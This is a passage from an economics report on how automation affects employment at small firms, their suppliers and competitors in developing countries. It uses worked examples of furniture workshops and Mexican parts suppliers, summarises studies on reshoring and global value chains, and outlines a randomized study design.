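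A study that counts only jobs at the sawmill supplying the adopter could easily overstate the gain. If a second sawmill supplies the competitors, it loses 0.7 of a job. The cutter might also waste less wood, and both sawmills would then sell less timber for each bed.

Customers gain from lower prices. A hotel that can furnish rooms more cheaply might open more of them and hire cleaners. Families who would have bought a bed anyway have money left over. If a bed used to cost $100, an 8 per cent price cut saves the shop's original 100 monthly customers $800 a month. That is more than one carpenter's pay, which was $600 a month for making ten beds at $60 each in wages. If customers spend their savings on haircuts or cooked food, they could create work in the town, although carpenters who lose their jobs will spend less.

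Several things determine whether this extra work stays in the country:

- **Parts and materials.** As Arias and colleagues point out, automation brings smaller gains to domestic suppliers if firms import most of their inputs. A workshop that switches to imported chipboard because its new cutter needs perfectly flat sheets could even reduce work at the local sawmill.
- **The machine.** In a country that builds robots, an order for one creates factory work. In most developing countries the work is abroad, apart from installation and repairs.
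- **Profits.** A local owner may spend them on a new house, while a foreign company may send them to its shareholders.
- **Services.** Haircuts and building repairs have to happen nearby. Design or accounting can move to another country.

The evidence that these gains can be substantial comes mainly from large factories. As described earlier, Calì and Presidente found more hiring at Indonesian plants whose customers used robots, and exposed districts in Viet Nam gained jobs in services and construction. A small workshop that buys one cutter from abroad and sells only in its own town would have a much weaker effect.

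### Robots in customers' countries

A small firm can also lose work to a robot in another country. Suppose a Mexican workshop makes steel brackets for a larger Mexican company, which assembles seat frames for an American carmaker. A bracket costs $2.50 delivered from Mexico and $4 if an American worker welds it. A robot lowers the American cost to $2.20, so the carmaker moves the work to the United States, which economists call reshoring. The workshop loses its orders even though it never exported anything itself.

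Automation could also add jobs at the workshop. If the carmaker automates its paint shop instead, its cars become cheaper and it may sell more of them. It would then need more seat frames, and the workshop would need more welders. The effect on a supplier's jobs depends on whether the robot does the supplier's task or a different one, and on how much the customer's sales grow.

Researchers have found evidence of both job gains and job losses outside the adopting firm. Arias and colleagues cite studies by Faber on Mexico, Kugler and co-authors on Colombia, and Stemmler on Brazil as showing that developing countries suffered when automation led rich countries to bring production home. They contrast these studies with work by Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, who found that automation in rich countries can increase imports from poorer ones.

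Both findings can be true, partly because imports and jobs are different outcomes. Suppose the carmaker buys $10 million of brackets and $10 million of wiring from Mexico each year. Making brackets employs 40 people per million dollars of sales, and making wiring employs 20.

| | Before | After the carmaker automates |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket imports | $10 million | $6 million |
| Wiring imports | $10 million | $15 million |
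| Total imports | $20 million | $21 million |
| Jobs making brackets | 400 | 240 |
| Jobs making wiring | 200 | 300 |
| Total jobs | 600 | 540 |

Imports rise by 5 per cent while employment falls by 10 per cent. A study of trade would show a gain, while a comparison of Mexican towns would show losses wherever bracket makers were concentrated. If wiring were more labour-intensive, total employment could have risen, but the bracket towns would still have lost jobs.

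Differences between industries could also produce opposite results. Robots are good at welding metal but still poor at sewing soft cloth, so robots abroad threaten a bracket maker more than a shirt maker. The period matters too, because foreign customers may be moving production for other reasons at the same time, as they were in Viet Nam. A supplier whose customers were already thinking of leaving would be more likely to be hurt by the same technology.

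Bontadini, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to Digital Automation and Jobs in Global Value Chains*, a working paper from Luiss University in Rome, separated some of these effects. A global value chain splits production across countries, with firms in each supplying a stage or component. In simplified form, the researchers break down the number of jobs an industry has in such a chain as:

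jobs = workers per dollar of value added × industry's share of the final product's value × final sales

Suppose final sales are $100 million, and a country's parts makers contribute 10 per cent of that value and employ 40 people for each million dollars they contribute, or 400 people in all. If automation reduces the labour they need for each dollar of output by 15 per cent and final sales rise by 15 per cent, they employ 391. Employment barely changes because two large effects nearly cancel out.

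Bontadini and colleagues applied a fuller version of this calculation to data on 74 countries, and related the changes between 2012 and 2019 to exposure to nine groups of digital technologies. In most cases they found no clear link with total employment, because labour savings and growth in demand offset each other. Exposure was mostly associated with labour savings in manufacturing and with larger markets in services. For example, manufacturers more exposed to computer vision, software that interprets images, needed less labour per dollar of value added, while service industries more exposed to it gained jobs that depended on foreign demand.

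The exposure measure combines the wording of patents with each country's earlier investment in computer equipment, so it shows the potential to use a technology, not actual use. It also reflects exposure in the country where the jobs are, so the results don't show what happens to a Mexican supplier when its American customer automates. Bontadini and colleagues present the results as correlations.

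They do show which countries' jobs depend most on foreign demand. The share is almost one in four in Viet Nam and Malaysia, but fairly small in Pakistan and Bangladesh. The fall in South Asian job adverts at suppliers to global value chains, described earlier, suggests that AI can also affect suppliers through their foreign customers.

### When competitors automate first

The workshop cannot stay as it was once its competitors charge lower prices, although this report has so far treated that as its alternative to automating.

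Suppose the town has many ten-worker shops and they all face the demand described above. A shop's elasticity is 4 if it changes its price alone, and 1.5 if every shop does. With prices measured relative to their old level, each shop's sales are:

sales = 100 × (own price)^(−4) × (average price)^2.5

If all the other shops buy cutters and lower their prices by 8 per cent, a shop that still works by hand sells 19 per cent fewer beds. The table shows how many workers the hand shop needs in each case.

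| | Competitors work by hand | Competitors automate |
|---|---|---|
| The shop works by hand | 10.0 | 8.1 |
| The shop automates | 11.2 | 9.1 |

The shop employs about one more person if it automates than if it doesn't, whatever its competitors do. But if all the shops automate, each ends up with fewer workers than it started with.

In the table, the hand workshop lost 1.9 jobs because of competitors' machines. It could have saved only about one of those jobs by buying its own machine. It would have lost the other 0.9 anyway, much as the Tanzanian shoe factory in the earlier example lost most of its jobs even though it bought the machine.

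Preventing all of a town's bed makers from automating would protect their jobs only if customers could not buy cheaper beds elsewhere. If a factory in the next city has already automated, the town's bed makers can lose sales and jobs to it.

Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, compared Chinese prefectures (administrative areas around cities) and found signs that robot adoption can protect jobs when export growth slows. For an average export shock, going from fairly low to fairly high adoption raised employment by about 0.16 percentage points relative to other areas. The effect is small, and some of the protected jobs may have come at the expense of other prefectures. It also seems at odds with Giuntella and colleagues' finding that people in Chinese cities with more robots were less likely to have a job. Perhaps robots reduce employment in normal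 times but protect some jobs when exporters are struggling.

Buying a machine will not save every small firm. A two-person shop with only 40 hours of cutting a month would still lose money on the $6,000 cutter, and falling bed prices would make the loan harder to repay. It might do better to rent time on a competitor's machine, or to make carved or made-to-measure furniture that the cutter can't produce. Some owners will close the business and take a job at a larger workshop, so the closure won't necessarily end their livelihood.

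### Measuring the cost of not adopting

To estimate this loss, researchers could adapt the design of the Chinese loan trial. They would offer cutters to most workshops in some towns, half in others and none in the rest, choosing both the towns and the workshops at random. The towns would have to be far enough apart to share few customers.

Comparing hand workshops in the towns with many cutters to those in towns without any would show how much competitors' automation had hurt them. Comparing workshops that were and weren't offered a cutter in the same town would show how much of that harm they could have avoided by automating. Since some owners would refuse the cutter and others would buy one without an offer, the researchers would have to adjust for actual use, including rented machine time.

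Researchers would need a list of every furniture maker in each town before the cutting machines arrived, including unregistered workshops and people working alone at home. Interviewers would then have to record whether the owners and workers had work, how many hours they worked and how much they earned, even if their business had closed.

The hardest information to collect would be what the adopters' new customers would otherwise have done. Owners could ask buyers whether they would have gone to another local workshop, bought an imported bed or kept their old one. Answers to such questions are unreliable, so the researchers would also need sales records from the other workshops and prices and quantities for imported furniture. With these, they could work out whether more than 29 per cent of the adopters' extra sales had come from other local workshops, the share above which the market in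 the example loses jobs.
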